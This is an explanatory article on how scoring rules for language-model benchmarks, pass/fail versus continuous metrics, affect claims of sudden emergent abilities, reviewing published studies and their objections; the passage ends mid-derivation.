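# Pass/fail benchmarks, continuous scores and claims of sudden AI capability jumps

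## What counts as a capability jump, and the two ways of scoring it

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items for an AI model and a rule for scoring the model's answers. Suppose one item is 15 + 23, and a language model answers 37 instead of 38. If the rule gives credit only for fully correct answers, the model scores 0, the same as a model that answers 92. If the rule gives credit for each correct digit, 37 scores half a point because the 3 is right, and 92 still scores 0.

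The choice of score hardly matters for one item, but it matters more when comparing a series of models. Researchers usually test several models of increasing size. On some tasks, the all-or-nothing score has stayed near zero for most of the series and then risen steeply at the last step, while a partial-credit score computed from the same answers can climb steadily throughout. Since 2022 researchers have disagreed about which curve describes the capability, which bears on whether anyone can predict a dangerous capability before it appears.

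### Tasks, metrics and some worked scores

A task is what the model has to do, such as adding two numbers, unscrambling a word or answering a question about contract law. A metric is the rule that turns the model's outputs, or the probabilities behind them, into a number. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo stress in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that a benchmark's designer chooses the two separately. They count 39 preferred metrics in BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tasks for language models.

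A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Suppose the correct answer is 38 and each digit is a token. The model gives 3 a probability of 0.9 as the first digit, then gives 7 a probability of 0.5 and 8 a probability of 0.4 as the second. If it always writes the most likely token, it answers 37. Its per-token accuracy, the probability it assigns to the correct token, is 0.9 for the first digit and 0.4 for the second.

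Exact match gives 1 if the output is identical to the target and 0 otherwise. If the target is 38, an answer of 37 scores 0. Token edit distance counts the additions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the answer into the target, so lower is better. An answer of 37 needs one substitution and 92 needs two. The count doesn't reflect place value, so 39 and 98 are both one edit from 38, although 39 is off by 1 and 98 is off by 60.

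Log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the correct answer, regardless of what it wrote. For 38, that probability is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, and its natural logarithm is −1.02. Cross-entropy loss flips the sign and averages over the tokens, which gives 0.51 here, and again lower is better. If a slightly better model raised the probability of the 8 to 0.45 and left the 7 at 0.5, the loss would fall to 0.45, but the model would still answer 37 and score 0 on exact match.

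*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a test of four-option questions in 57 subjects. The model's answer to each question is whichever of the letters A to D it gives the highest probability, and multiple-choice accuracy is the share of questions on which that letter is right. If the right answer is A, a model that assigns 0.3, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 to the four letters scores 0 on that question, while a model that assigns 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 scores 1.

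The Brier score uses all four probabilities. In the form that *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) applies to MMLU, it is

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{C}(y_{ij}-p_{ij})^2$$

where N is the number of questions, C the number of options, p the probability that the model gives to an option, and y is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. The two models above score 0.70 and 0.50, and one that spreads its probability evenly scores 0.75. Lower is better. For outcomes with only two values, such as pass and fail, *PredictaBoard* (2025), a benchmark of how well one can predict a model's success on single items, uses a shorter form with one squared difference per item. A forecast of 0.7 for an item that the model then passes costs 0.09. Summing over both outcomes would double that to 0.18, so Brier scores from different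 papers are not always comparable.

Exact match and multiple-choice accuracy are pass/fail scores because each item gets 1 or 0. A continuous proxy is a graded score, such as log-likelihood or the Brier score, that researchers report in place of a pass/fail one. A softer rubric is any way of scoring the same task that gives partial credit.

### The 2022 definition and two of its cases

A language model's cross-entropy loss on general text, where lower is better, falls along a smooth curve as developers add parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), training data and computing power. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) contrasts this with performance on single tasks, which sometimes rose abruptly. The paper compares the loss to seasonal averages and single-task performance to daily weather, since single values can vary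 much more than a broad average does.

A few months later, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) defined emergent abilities in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and they infer that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. On a graph, performance stays near random up to some critical scale and then rises well above random. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) say in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* that academic papers use this definition most. Applying it requires judgement about what counts as "near random". Two of Wei's co-authors sorted 210 BIG-Bench tasks by hand, and Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the criterion is potentially subjective.

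One of their cases is arithmetic, tested with three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. GPT-3, a family of language models that OpenAI described in 2020, has eight sizes from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. Its models scored close to zero until about 2 × 10²² FLOP of training compute, the level of the 13-billion-parameter model. (A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a basic step of computer arithmetic.) Scores for LaMDA, a family of models from Google, rose above zero only at about 10²³ FLOP and 68 billion parameters.

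The 13-billion-parameter threshold in Wei and colleagues' account marks the first visible departure from zero. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, reports that the 13-billion model got two-digit sums and differences right about half the time and every other operation less than 10% of the time. For three-digit addition, Ganguli and colleagues report accuracy of less than 1% for every model under 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. If the threshold were the size at which a model usually gets three-digit sums right, it would be 175 billion.

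The other case is MMLU, where random guessing earns 25%. Hendrycks and colleagues found that GPT-3 scored 25.9% at 2.7 billion parameters, 24.9% at 6.7 billion, 26.0% at 13 billion and 43.9% at 175 billion. Wei and colleagues added two model families from DeepMind, Gopher and Chinchilla. In all three families, models with roughly 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while the largest, with 70 to 280 billion parameters and trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ FLOP, did much better. Wei and colleagues thought that answering knowledge questions across many subjects might require scaling past that threshold, at least for models without access to outside documents.

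These thresholds are out of date. Leading models now score above 90% on MMLU, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and even in 2020 parameter count did not determine the threshold. Hendrycks and colleagues also tested UnifiedQA, an 11-billion-parameter model with extra training on other question-answering datasets, and it scored 48.9%, higher than the largest GPT-3. Wei and colleagues themselves note that PaLM, with 62 billion parameters, beat chance on 14 BIG-Bench tasks where GPT-3, with 175 billion, and LaMDA, with 137 billion, did not. They suggest better training data and architectural differences as possible reasons.

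### Sudden along which axis

Whether a capability seems to arrive suddenly depends on what the graph's horizontal axis measures. Wei and colleagues mostly use training compute and repeat the graphs with parameter count. In most model families the two grow together, so the curves look alike. Chinchilla is an exception. It has a quarter of Gopher's parameters, but DeepMind trained it on about four times as much text, using nearly the same compute. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) reports an MMLU accuracy of 67.6% for Chinchilla, and *Scaling Language Models* (2021) reports 60.0% for Gopher. These two high scores are a factor of four apart when plotted against parameters, at 70 and 280 billion, but have almost the same horizontal position when plotted against compute, at about 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP.

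A third choice is the model's loss on general text. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* plots task scores against pre-training loss, and includes snapshots of models partway through training. A small model trained for a long time can then appear at the same point as a large one trained briefly. Losses are hard to compare between model families with different training data, a drawback Wei and colleagues note for a closely related measure.

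Public discussion mostly tracks capability by release date. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* charts the scores of leading systems from April 2023 to November 2025. On MATH, a mathematics benchmark, scores improve markedly with reasoning systems such as OpenAI's o1, which write out intermediate steps before answering. A jump over time can therefore reflect a new way of training or using models, and does not necessarily show how ability depends on model size.

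The spacing between model sizes matters as much as the choice of axis. The GPT-3 family has no model between 13 and 175 billion parameters, and the gaps in DeepMind's families are even wider in compute. The following ratios come from the model sizes that Wei and colleagues list.

| Family | Neighbouring models (parameters) | Growth in parameters | Growth in training compute | MMLU accuracy of the larger model |
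|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 13 and 175 billion | 13-fold | 14-fold | 43.9% |
| Gopher | 7.1 and 280 billion | 39-fold | 43-fold | 60.0% |
| Chinchilla | 7.1 and 70 billion | 10-fold | 66-fold | 67.6% |

In each row the smaller model performs at about chance. Whether performance rose steadily between the two model sizes or leapt at one particular size, the graph would show the same two points. Until the cause is known, it makes sense to call a rise between neighbouring models or dates an "apparent jump" if it is much larger than the earlier trend suggested.

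### Sharp is one claim, unpredictable is another

Schaeffer and colleagues identify two properties in the idea of an emergent ability. One is sharpness, meaning that the ability seems to go from absent to present at once, and the other is unpredictability, meaning that nobody could have foreseen the scale at which it would appear. They argue that the choice of metric produces most of the reported cases, but distinguishing sharpness from unpredictability is useful whether or not they are right.

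Sharpness describes a curve after the results are in. The makers of BIG-Bench measure it with an emergence score, which divides the total rise by the typical step:

$$\text{emergence score} = \pm\,\frac{\max_i y_i-\min_i y_i}{\sqrt{\text{median}\,(y_i-y_{i-1})^2}}$$

Here the y values are the scores of the models in order of size, and the sign is positive if the best score comes from a larger model than the worst. For the four GPT-3 results on MMLU, the total rise is 19.0 points and the median step is 1.1 points, so the emergence score is about 17. Four models that covered the same 19 points in equal steps would get 3. The formula uses model size only to put the models in order, so the 13-fold size gap before the last GPT-3 model counts as one step, just like the roughly twofold gaps before it.

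Whether a sharp change is predictable depends on what the forecaster can observe beforehand. Water freezes within a fraction of a degree, but anyone with a thermometer can predict when. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) claims something similar for induction heads, components of a language model that continue a repeated pattern by copying what followed it earlier. The method uses an internal change that precedes these components to predict when they will form in each training run. To check for false alarms, the researchers also ran training with the capability blocked. The simple warning sign raised no false alarms in ten such runs on simple languages, but ten out of ten on a language built to fool it. A combined sign raised none on either and tracked the timing of emergence with a correlation of 1.000. This is good evidence that a sharp change can be predictable, but it covers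 only one internal mechanism and is far from forecasting the exam score of a leading commercial model.

A change can also look gradual on average but be hard to predict for a single model. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) describes earlier work in which, on many tasks, models of the same size either solved the task reliably or failed entirely. The outcome depends on the model's random seed, the number that fixes its random starting state, and the share of models that succeed rises with size. The average over many seeds could therefore rise gradually with size, but a developer who can afford only one large training run cannot tell from that average whether the model will succeed.

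### Why the metric matters for dangerous capabilities

A developer who wants to know whether the next model can break into a computer network unaided has results only from existing models. Ganguli and colleagues warn that harmful abilities absent from small models may appear in large ones, and may be hard to anticipate. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) notes that such surprises are a problem for deployment and governance, especially if the ability is something like deception.

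A forecaster's evidence depends on the metric. If the test records only complete break-ins and every existing model scores 0, extending the trend predicts another 0. Credit for each completed step might show successive models getting further, which could let the developer strengthen its safeguards earlier. But the damage of concern comes from a complete break-in, and an attacker who completes three-quarters of the steps may still fail to get in. A rising partial score can therefore cause alarm about a capability that is years away or never arrives. The forecaster also needs to know how the partial score relates to success on that particular task, which a smooth curve alone doesn't show.

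How far a forecaster can rely on a score also depends on how developers use it. Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. If a developer trains or selects models to raise a benchmark score, that score can rise without a matching gain in the underlying ability. This applies to both partial-credit and pass/fail scores.

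## How pass/fail scoring can turn steady improvement into a jump

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that a rise like GPT-3's on three-digit addition can happen without any sudden change in the models. They say larger models get single tokens right steadily more often, and the sharp curve comes mainly from the rule that turns those tokens into a score. They attribute it partly to test sets too small to show the rare successes of small models, and to having too few models at the large end of the series.

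### From a falling loss to a rising exact-match score

The argument starts from the smooth fall of cross-entropy loss as models grow. Suppose that the loss per token follows a power law in the number of parameters N:

$$\text{loss}(N)=\left(\frac{N}{c}\right)^{\alpha},\qquad c>0,\ \alpha<0$$

Under a power law, multiplying N by a fixed factor always multiplies the loss by a fixed factor. With α = −0.3, a tenfold growth in parameters halves the loss. Schaeffer and colleagues use this form as an illustration. Their argument requires only that the loss fall smoothly.

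Because the loss on a token is minus the logarithm of the correct token's probability, undoing the logarithm gives the per-token accuracy:

$$p(N)=\exp\left(-\text{loss}(N)\right)$$

A loss of 0.69 corresponds to p = 0.5, and a loss of 0.105 to p = 0.9. As the loss falls towards 0, p rises towards 1.

Now suppose the answer has L tokens and the metric is exact match, so the model must get all of them right. If it has the same chance p on every token, and an error on one token makes an error on another neither more nor less likely, the chances multiply:

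$$\text{exact match}(N)\approx p(N)^{L}=\exp\left(-L\left(\frac{N}{c}\right)^{\alpha}\right)$$

Token edit distance adds up errors instead. Each of the L tokens is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected distance is

$$\text{edit distance}(N)\approx L\,\left(1-p(N)\right)$$

The true distance is somewhat higher, because this formula ignores answers that are too long or too short.

The table gives the results of both formulas for answers of 5 and 20 tokens. The second column shows how much larger each model would have to be than the first if α = −0.3.

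| Per-token accuracy p | Relative model size | Exact match, L = 5 | Edit distance, L = 5 | Exact match, L = 20 | Edit distance, L = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.03 | 2.5 | 0.000001 | 10 |
| 0.70 | 9 | 0.17 | 1.5 | 0.0008 | 6 |
| 0.80 | 44 | 0.33 | 1.0 | 0.01 | 4 |
| 0.90 | 530 | 0.59 | 0.5 | 0.12 | 2 |
| 0.95 | 5,900 | 0.77 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 1 |

Raising per-token accuracy p from 0.5 to 0.7 adds 14 percentage points to exact match on five tokens, while raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 adds 42 points. Edit distance falls by 1 both times. The contrast is greater on 20 tokens. A model that gets 80% of its tokens right produces a perfect answer only about 1.2% of the time, while one that gets 99% right does so 82% of the time.

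This happens because the slope of p^L, which is L × p^(L−1), rises with p. For five tokens, one extra percentage point of per-token accuracy adds about 0.3 points of exact match for a model at p = 0.5 but 3.3 points, about ten times as much, for a model at p = 0.9.

On a graph with a logarithmic size axis, which is the usual kind, requiring longer answers shifts this formula's curve toward larger models without making the climb steeper. L multiplies the loss, so a 20-token answer at a given loss has the same chance of being perfect as a 5-token answer at four times that loss. With α = −0.3, the 20-token curve is therefore the 5-token curve moved to models about a hundred times larger. Per-token accuracy is the case L = 1, so its curve has the same shape, further to the left. Longer answers move the long, flat start of the curve into the range of model sizes that researchers have tested.

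Multiplication alone doesn't produce a sudden jump, since the five-token exact-match score in the table rises from 3% to 59% only after parameters grow 530-fold. Gaps between model sizes can make that rise look abrupt, which is why Schaeffer and colleagues list sparse sampling of large models as a separate cause.

The GPT-3 addition scores offer a rough check. If exact match has the form above, the scores of 8% at 13 billion parameters and 80% at 175 billion determine the curve, with α at about −0.93 whatever the value of L. Extending the curve down to 6 billion parameters gives 0.6%, and Ganguli and colleagues report less than 1% for every model below that size. So a smooth curve can fit the apparent jump. But this is weak evidence for the formula, because a curve with two adjustable numbers can fit any two points, which leaves only the scores below 1% to test it. The fit also requires the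 loss on these sums to fall elevenfold between the two largest models, and the formula doesn't explain why it should fall that fast.

### A threshold on a continuous quantity

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this in 2022. They noted that scoring long answers by exact match may make many small improvements look like emergence. But they thought this was at best an incomplete explanation, because performance also jumps on classification tasks such as multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single letter.

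Schaeffer and colleagues respond with a second way that scoring can make steady improvement look sudden. Multiple-choice accuracy gives full credit when the model assigns the right option the highest probability, however small the lead, and no credit otherwise. The score on a question therefore jumps from 0 to 1 at a threshold, whereas exact match stretches some parts of the scale and squeezes others. Suppose four models of increasing size give the right one of two options a probability of 0.45, 0.48, 0.51 and 0.54. Their accuracy scores on that question are 0, 0, 1 and 1. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, fall almost evenly when summed over both options, from 0.61 to 0.54, 0.48 and 0.42.

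Alpay and Alakkad (2026) prove this formally in *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence*. Suppose a confidence s never falls as models grow and approaches 1, and a metric is 0 when s is below some threshold and 1 otherwise. If s starts below the threshold, the metric must jump at some point, no matter how small a limit is set on each increase in s. In their example, s = 1 − 1/λ, where λ is scale, and the threshold is 0.9. The metric jumps from 0 to 1 at λ = 10, although s rises by only about 0.011 between λ = 9 and λ = 10. They also show that if the metric is instead a uniformly continuous function of s, sufficiently small steps in s produce only small steps in the score.

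They also treat items that need k correct fields at once, which is the p^L model under another name. If the shortfall 1 − s is at most a × λ^(−α), with α now positive, the exact-match probability is sure to reach a threshold τ by the scale

$$\lambda=\left(\frac{k\,a}{1-\tau}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

This scale is k^(1/α) times the scale for a single field. In the example above, the probability of passing an item with five fields is certain to reach 0.9 by λ = 50, and it actually reaches 0.9 at λ = 48.

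The theorem shows that a thresholded score can jump without a jump in the underlying confidence. A sudden change in confidence would also make the score jump, so the theorem doesn't show that any particular jump happened without one.

Pass/fail scoring makes a whole benchmark jump only when many of its questions are about equally hard for the model. Each question flips from fail to pass at its own point, and if those points are far apart, the share of questions answered correctly rises gradually. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, writes the benchmark score as the probability that a varying latent score exceeds a threshold. If the latent score is normally distributed across questions with a standard deviation of 0.25 units, moving its average from half a unit below the threshold to half a unit above it raises the pass rate from 2%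 to 98%. With a standard deviation of 2 units, the same move raises the pass rate from 40% to 60%.

*Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) provides some evidence on what the latent quantity might be. It compares 12 BIG-Bench tasks on which accuracy rises gradually with 6 on which it jumps late. For each task, it measures the perplexity (the exponential of the loss per token) of the correct and incorrect options separately. At first both perplexities fall as the model improves on general text, so the model finds right and wrong answers alike more plausible. They separate only late in the series, and accuracy improves as they do. This fits the threshold account, because the correct answer gains probability long before accuracy improves. But it also complicates that account, because accuracy depends on the gap between right and wrong options, and that gap may itself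 start to open late, even while the probability of the correct answer rises smoothly.

Zhao describes another source of apparent jumps, which doesn't involve a threshold. A benchmark may mix easy and hard items whose scores move in opposite directions. Suppose it has equal numbers of each. If accuracy falls from 60% to 40% on the easy items and rises from 0% to 20% on the hard ones, the overall score stays at 30%. If accuracy on the easy items then holds steady while accuracy on the hard ones keeps rising, the overall score begins to rise and the improvement appears sudden. Scoring the two groups separately would reveal the earlier progress on the hard items without changing the metric.

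### Tests too small to register rare successes

Even a smooth exact-match curve can look flat at zero if the test has few items. Schaeffer and colleagues borrow the term "resolution" from measuring instruments, where it means the smallest interval an instrument can measure. A 100-item test can only give scores in whole percentages. In the extreme case of a single coin flip, the estimated chance of heads can only be 0% or 100%.

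A model with p = 0.25 has about a 1 in 1,000 chance (0.25⁵) of getting a five-token answer entirely right. On a 100-item test, it would average 0.1 perfect answers and score zero about 91% of the time. If each token is a digit, though, random guessing would succeed once in 100,000 attempts, so the model is about a hundred times better than chance. A researcher would need roughly 3,000 items for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

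A somewhat larger model with p = 0.35 has an exact-match rate of 0.5%, five times higher, but it will still score zero on 100 items about 59% of the time. Those 100 answers contain 500 tokens. The first model should get about 125 of them right and the second about 175, a difference that is easy to see. Partial credit helps here partly because it scores five tokens per item instead of one answer.

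A zero on a small test is weak evidence that an ability is absent. If a model fails all 100 items, its true success rate could plausibly be as high as 3%, since a model with that rate would score zero about one time in twenty. Testing on more items can show whether a small model's accuracy is zero or merely low, without changing the metric.

### Rescoring the published jumps

This line of argument began with the 2022 paper that introduced the BIG-Bench benchmark. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, it reported that changes in accuracy on a task could look sharp and unpredictable when changes in cross-entropy did not, and suggested that the metric might be partly responsible. Wei and colleagues repeated the analysis on six BIG-Bench tasks they had classed as emergent. Cross-entropy loss on the correct answer improved even among small models whose exact match, accuracy or BLEU score (a measure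 of overlap with a reference text) stayed close to random.

Wei and colleagues concluded from this that the pass/fail scores had masked real progress, but that the smooth loss curves did not explain why those scores jumped or make it possible to predict the scale at which they would. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to explain the jumps and derived testable predictions.

Their first test used GPT-3 and InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained further to follow instructions. Four models were then available through OpenAI's public interface, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two 2-digit numbers and added two 4-digit numbers, with two solved examples in each prompt. On answers of four or five digits, accuracy followed the familiar pattern of staying near zero and then rising steeply. When the researchers scored the same outputs by token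 edit distance, the improvement was gradual.

Both graphs use the same models, prompts and answers, so only the scoring can explain the difference between the curves.

Generating more test items improved the resolution. On the larger test, every model in the family scored above chance on exact match, including those that had seemed unable to do the task. Both metrics also changed with answer length roughly as the formulas predict, with accuracy falling by a similar factor for each extra digit and edit distance growing by a similar amount. This result is more informative than the change in the curve's shape because it tests a specific consequence of the p^L model, not just the general idea that softer metrics produce smoother curves.

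The second test covered models other than GPT-3. Most of the model families in the emergence literature were closed to outside researchers, so Schaeffer and colleagues couldn't rescore their outputs and examined the published BIG-Bench results instead. They reasoned that if an ability really emerges in a model family, it should do so under every reasonable metric. Using BIG-Bench's emergence score, they found sharp rises under at most 5 of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics. Because that score can only suggest emergence, they also checked a hand-annotated list of emergent abilities published by Jason Wei. The cases on it involved only 4 of the 39 metrics, and more than 92% of them used either multiple-choice accuracy or exact match.

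Even a metric that gives partial credit can turn steady improvement into a steep rise. ROUGE-L-Sum, another metric that showed possible emergence, compares a text with one or more reference texts by the longest sequence of words they share in order, and it can combine matches from several references. Models with few errors benefit disproportionately, because one reference can make up for a mismatch with another. In a simulation, the score dropped sharply when the per-token error rate rose only from 5% to 10%.

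LaMDA's outputs were available through BIG-Bench, so Schaeffer and colleagues could rescore the tasks on which it appeared to show emergent abilities under multiple-choice accuracy. When they used the Brier score instead, the jumps disappeared. This result is the most direct reply to Wei and colleagues' objection about classification tasks, although it covers only one model family.

If a metric can create a jump, it should be possible to create one where nobody has reported any. For their third test, Schaeffer and colleagues therefore tried to induce abrupt transitions in the measured abilities of image models, where they knew of none.

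They first trained small autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it, on CIFAR100, a standard collection of photographs. The average squared error of the reconstructions fell smoothly as the networks grew. The researchers then scored the same networks by the share of images with an error below a fixed cutoff. With cutoffs of 0.003 and 0.004, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly as the networks grew.

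They ran a similar test on transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, trained to classify handwritten characters. Accuracy on single characters rose steadily with network size. When a network got credit only for classifying every character in a sequence correctly, the curve resembled that of a published emergent ability. Convolutional networks, an older design for images, showed the same pattern on handwritten digits, especially when the graph included only a few network sizes. The p^L formula applies here too. A network that classifies 70% of single digits correctly will get ten in a row right 3% of the time, and one that classifies 99% correctly will do so 90% of the time.

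These image experiments show that the choice of metric alone can produce a convincing jump. But a sudden internal change could produce a curve of the same shape, so the experiments can't show that the metric caused the jumps in language models. The evidence on that question comes from rescoring GPT-3 and LaMDA.

### Objections to the argument

The p^L formula assumes that a model is equally likely to err on every token and that its errors are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that neither assumption is true but defend the formula as an approximation that reproduces the general shape of the published curves.

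If a model picks each token at random according to its own probabilities, its chance of producing the exact answer to a question is the product of the probabilities it gives to the correct tokens, each computed with the earlier correct tokens already in place. This is true whether or not the tokens are independent. The error comes from using a single p in place of probabilities that differ across tokens and questions.

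The simple formula can underestimate exact match when a test's questions vary in difficulty. Suppose a model has p = 0.99 on every token of half the questions and p = 0.3 on every token of the rest. Averaging the losses gives p = 0.54, from which the formula predicts 5% exact match on five-token answers. The true figure is 48%, because the model gets nearly all the easy questions right. When the model samples its answers, the formula never overestimates average exact match. A wide mix of difficulties also tends to spread the rise over more model sizes, so the formula can make a jump seem more likely than it would be on a real test.

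Variation between the tokens of one answer creates a more serious problem, because a smooth average over tokens can hide a sudden improvement in one part of the task. Suppose a model is certain to get four of the five tokens right but has only a 10% chance on the fifth, perhaps a digit that depends on a carry. Its average per-token accuracy is 82%, and p^L with p = 0.82 would give 37% exact match, but the true rate is 10%. If the next model has a 90% chance on the difficult token, exact match rises from 10% to 90%, while average per-token accuracy rises only from 82% to 98% and expected edit distance falls from 0.9 to 0.1. Someone looking at a graph of the softer score could easily take this for modest progress, although the new model usually gets the difficult step right and the old one usually failed it.

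A simpler weakness is that the GPT-3 evidence comes from only four models, and the largest is 26 times the size of the next. Edit distance fell gradually from one model to the next, but it could have dropped suddenly at some size between the two largest. For the same reason, a jump between those two models in the original graphs could have been a steady improvement.

The 92% figure is the share of annotated cases that appeared under two metrics. It is not the share of jumps that vanished after rescoring, which Schaeffer and colleagues could only try where they had the outputs. Its weight as evidence also depends on how often BIG-Bench uses those two metrics. If nearly all of its tasks used them, nearly all reported jumps would appear under them whatever the cause. Schaeffer and colleagues note that BIG-Bench often scores a task by several metrics, and that the others mostly show no emergence.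 This strengthens the evidence, but a metric can also fail to show a jump because it is insensitive to the ability in question.

The small experiment that Alpay and Alakkad attach to their theorem shows how hard it is to classify a real case. They gave nine language models six problems, each requiring the scale at which a formula crosses a threshold and the size of its increase there. Eight models got no problem fully right, and the ninth, Qwen3 14B, got all six. With half credit for each correct number, the eight weaker models scored between 0 and 1 out of 6 and Qwen3 14B scored 6, so the partial-credit score jumps too, although Alpay and Alakkad describe it as rising gradually and attribute the pass/fail jump to the scoring. Under the rule they propose for testing their theory, a discontinuity in the continuous score would be evidence of a genuine change. The experiment is therefore not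 a clear example of a jump created by the scoring. However, the nine models come from different developers and don't form a series of sizes, and Alpay and Alakkad say that the experiment isn't evidence for any of their theorems.

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* reports a visible tipping point in performance on three BIG-Bench tasks, even when performance is plotted against pre-training loss, a continuous measure.

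Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the emergent abilities reported up to then are likely a mirage created by the analysis, and they warn that some could be chance findings among a very large number of comparisons. They say explicitly that they are not claiming large language models cannot have emergent abilities. But elsewhere in the paper they call metric choice "likely wholly responsible for emergent abilities", which is a stronger claim than rescoring two model families can support.

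*AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), a news article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, presented the argument to the public in even bolder terms. In it, Schaeffer says that the mirage exists only because of the programmers' choice of metric. The article concludes that nobody needs to worry about stumbling on artificial general intelligence by accident, and quotes him as saying that if it emerges, "we should be able to see it coming".

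The experiments didn't test that last claim, which is about prediction. Schaeffer and colleagues rescored existing models and found that the new curves looked smooth. They didn't fit a curve to the smaller models, predict a larger model's score and check it. To predict a capability, someone would have to choose the right continuous score beforehand, extend its curve to a model that nobody has trained yet, and convert the result back into a rate of complete success. The last step can magnify small errors. On a 20-token answer, a predicted per-token accuracy of p = 0.90 implies 12% exact match and p = 0.95 implies 36%, so a five-point difference in p roughly triples the predicted exact-match rate.

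## Jumps that remain under continuous scores

When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic and LaMDA's multiple-choice answers, the jumps smoothed out. Other studies report jumps that persist after a similar change of metric. A "surviving jump" is an apparent jump that remains when the same outputs are rescored with a relevant softer rubric. The evidence ranges from bends that researchers noticed on a graph to a statistical test on 80 training runs.

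### Bends in the loss curve

On six BIG-Bench tasks, Wei and colleagues saw LaMDA's loss improve before its pass/fail scores. On three of these tasks (modified arithmetic, transliteration from the phonetic alphabet and word unscrambling), models trained with up to 10²² FLOP get almost everything wrong, and the loss curve has what they call an "elbow" at the scale where the error rate starts to fall.

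A power law alone doesn't make the loss start to fall faster as models grow. If each tenfold increase in size halves the loss, the loss falls from 1 to 0.5 and then to 0.25, so the curve flattens on a graph with a logarithmic size axis. If the curve instead steepened at about the size where the pass/fail score began to rise sharply, that would mean the models began to improve faster there.

The other three tasks are multiple-choice. On these, the average log-probabilities of the right and wrong options moved together among the smaller models and separated at a larger scale, where accuracy rose substantially. One of the tasks has only 32 questions, so each answer changes its score by about three percentage points.

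Wei and colleagues also plotted every BIG-Bench metric for three tasks with written answers, including some metrics that give partial credit for resemblance to a reference text. The jump appeared under all of them. This is a limited test, because a partial-credit metric can also rise steeply, as ROUGE-L-Sum did in Schaeffer and colleagues' simulation. The elbows are weak evidence too. They were identified by eye on graphs of one model family, and training compute grows fivefold between the models with 29 and 69 billion parameters.

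### A threshold in pre-training loss

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* offers a more controlled comparison. For this paper, researchers at Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University trained more than 30 models from scratch, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters. All the models share the same architecture, tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and mixture of English and Chinese training text. Three long runs, at 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, used 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each, and the researchers tested a snapshot about every 43 billion tokens. Another 28 shorter runs used at most 6 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens.

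The researchers tested the models on 12 datasets and plotted each score against pre-training loss. Models of different sizes fell on roughly the same curve, but on most tasks they didn't when scores were plotted against compute. On eight datasets, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss reached about 2.2 and then began to climb. These four are MMLU, the Chinese examination C-Eval, the school mathematics problem set GSM8K, and a Chinese translation of GSM8K.

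To check whether the scoring caused this, the researchers rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score. Both metrics also showed the turn. A small test set can't explain the flat stretch on MMLU, since the researchers used 14,042 questions, which gives a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points at 25% accuracy.

The Brier score also improved before the threshold, but the researchers argue that this early improvement doesn't show any ability to answer the questions. Suppose one model always gives option A a probability of 1, and another always gives each of the four options 0.25. Neither uses the question. If the right answers are spread evenly over the four letters, the first model has a Brier score of 1.5 and the second 0.75. A model can therefore improve from 1.5 to 0.75 just by becoming less overconfident. The measured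 Brier scores fell below 0.75 only once the loss had passed the threshold.

The researchers apply the same argument to Schaeffer and colleagues' result for LaMDA, where the jumps disappeared under the Brier score. They suspect that those Brier scores were averaged over the answer options, because one small model's score would otherwise be implausibly low. If so, guessing would score 0.25, 0.25, 0.1875 and 0.16 on the four tasks, and only the largest LaMDA model did better than guessing. The smooth curves would then show small models becoming less overconfident while still unable to tell right answers from wrong ones. This reading rests on a guess about how Schaeffer and colleagues computed the score. Even if it is correct, their point about prediction partly holds, since anyone could extend a smooth curve to the model size where it crosses the guessing level.

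The threshold of 2.2 is approximate. The researchers read it off the graphs and give no interval around it. It also applies only to their own models, because the loss depends on the tokenizer and the training text. Even a small error in the threshold matters for predicting which model will gain the ability. With the amount of training text held fixed, they assume that loss falls with the number of parameters N as

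$$L(N)=L_\infty+\left(\frac{N_0}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

where L∞ is the loss that remains however large the model becomes, and N₀ and α are constants. A model reaches a threshold loss η at the size

$$N^{*}=N_0\,(\eta-L_\infty)^{-1/\alpha}$$

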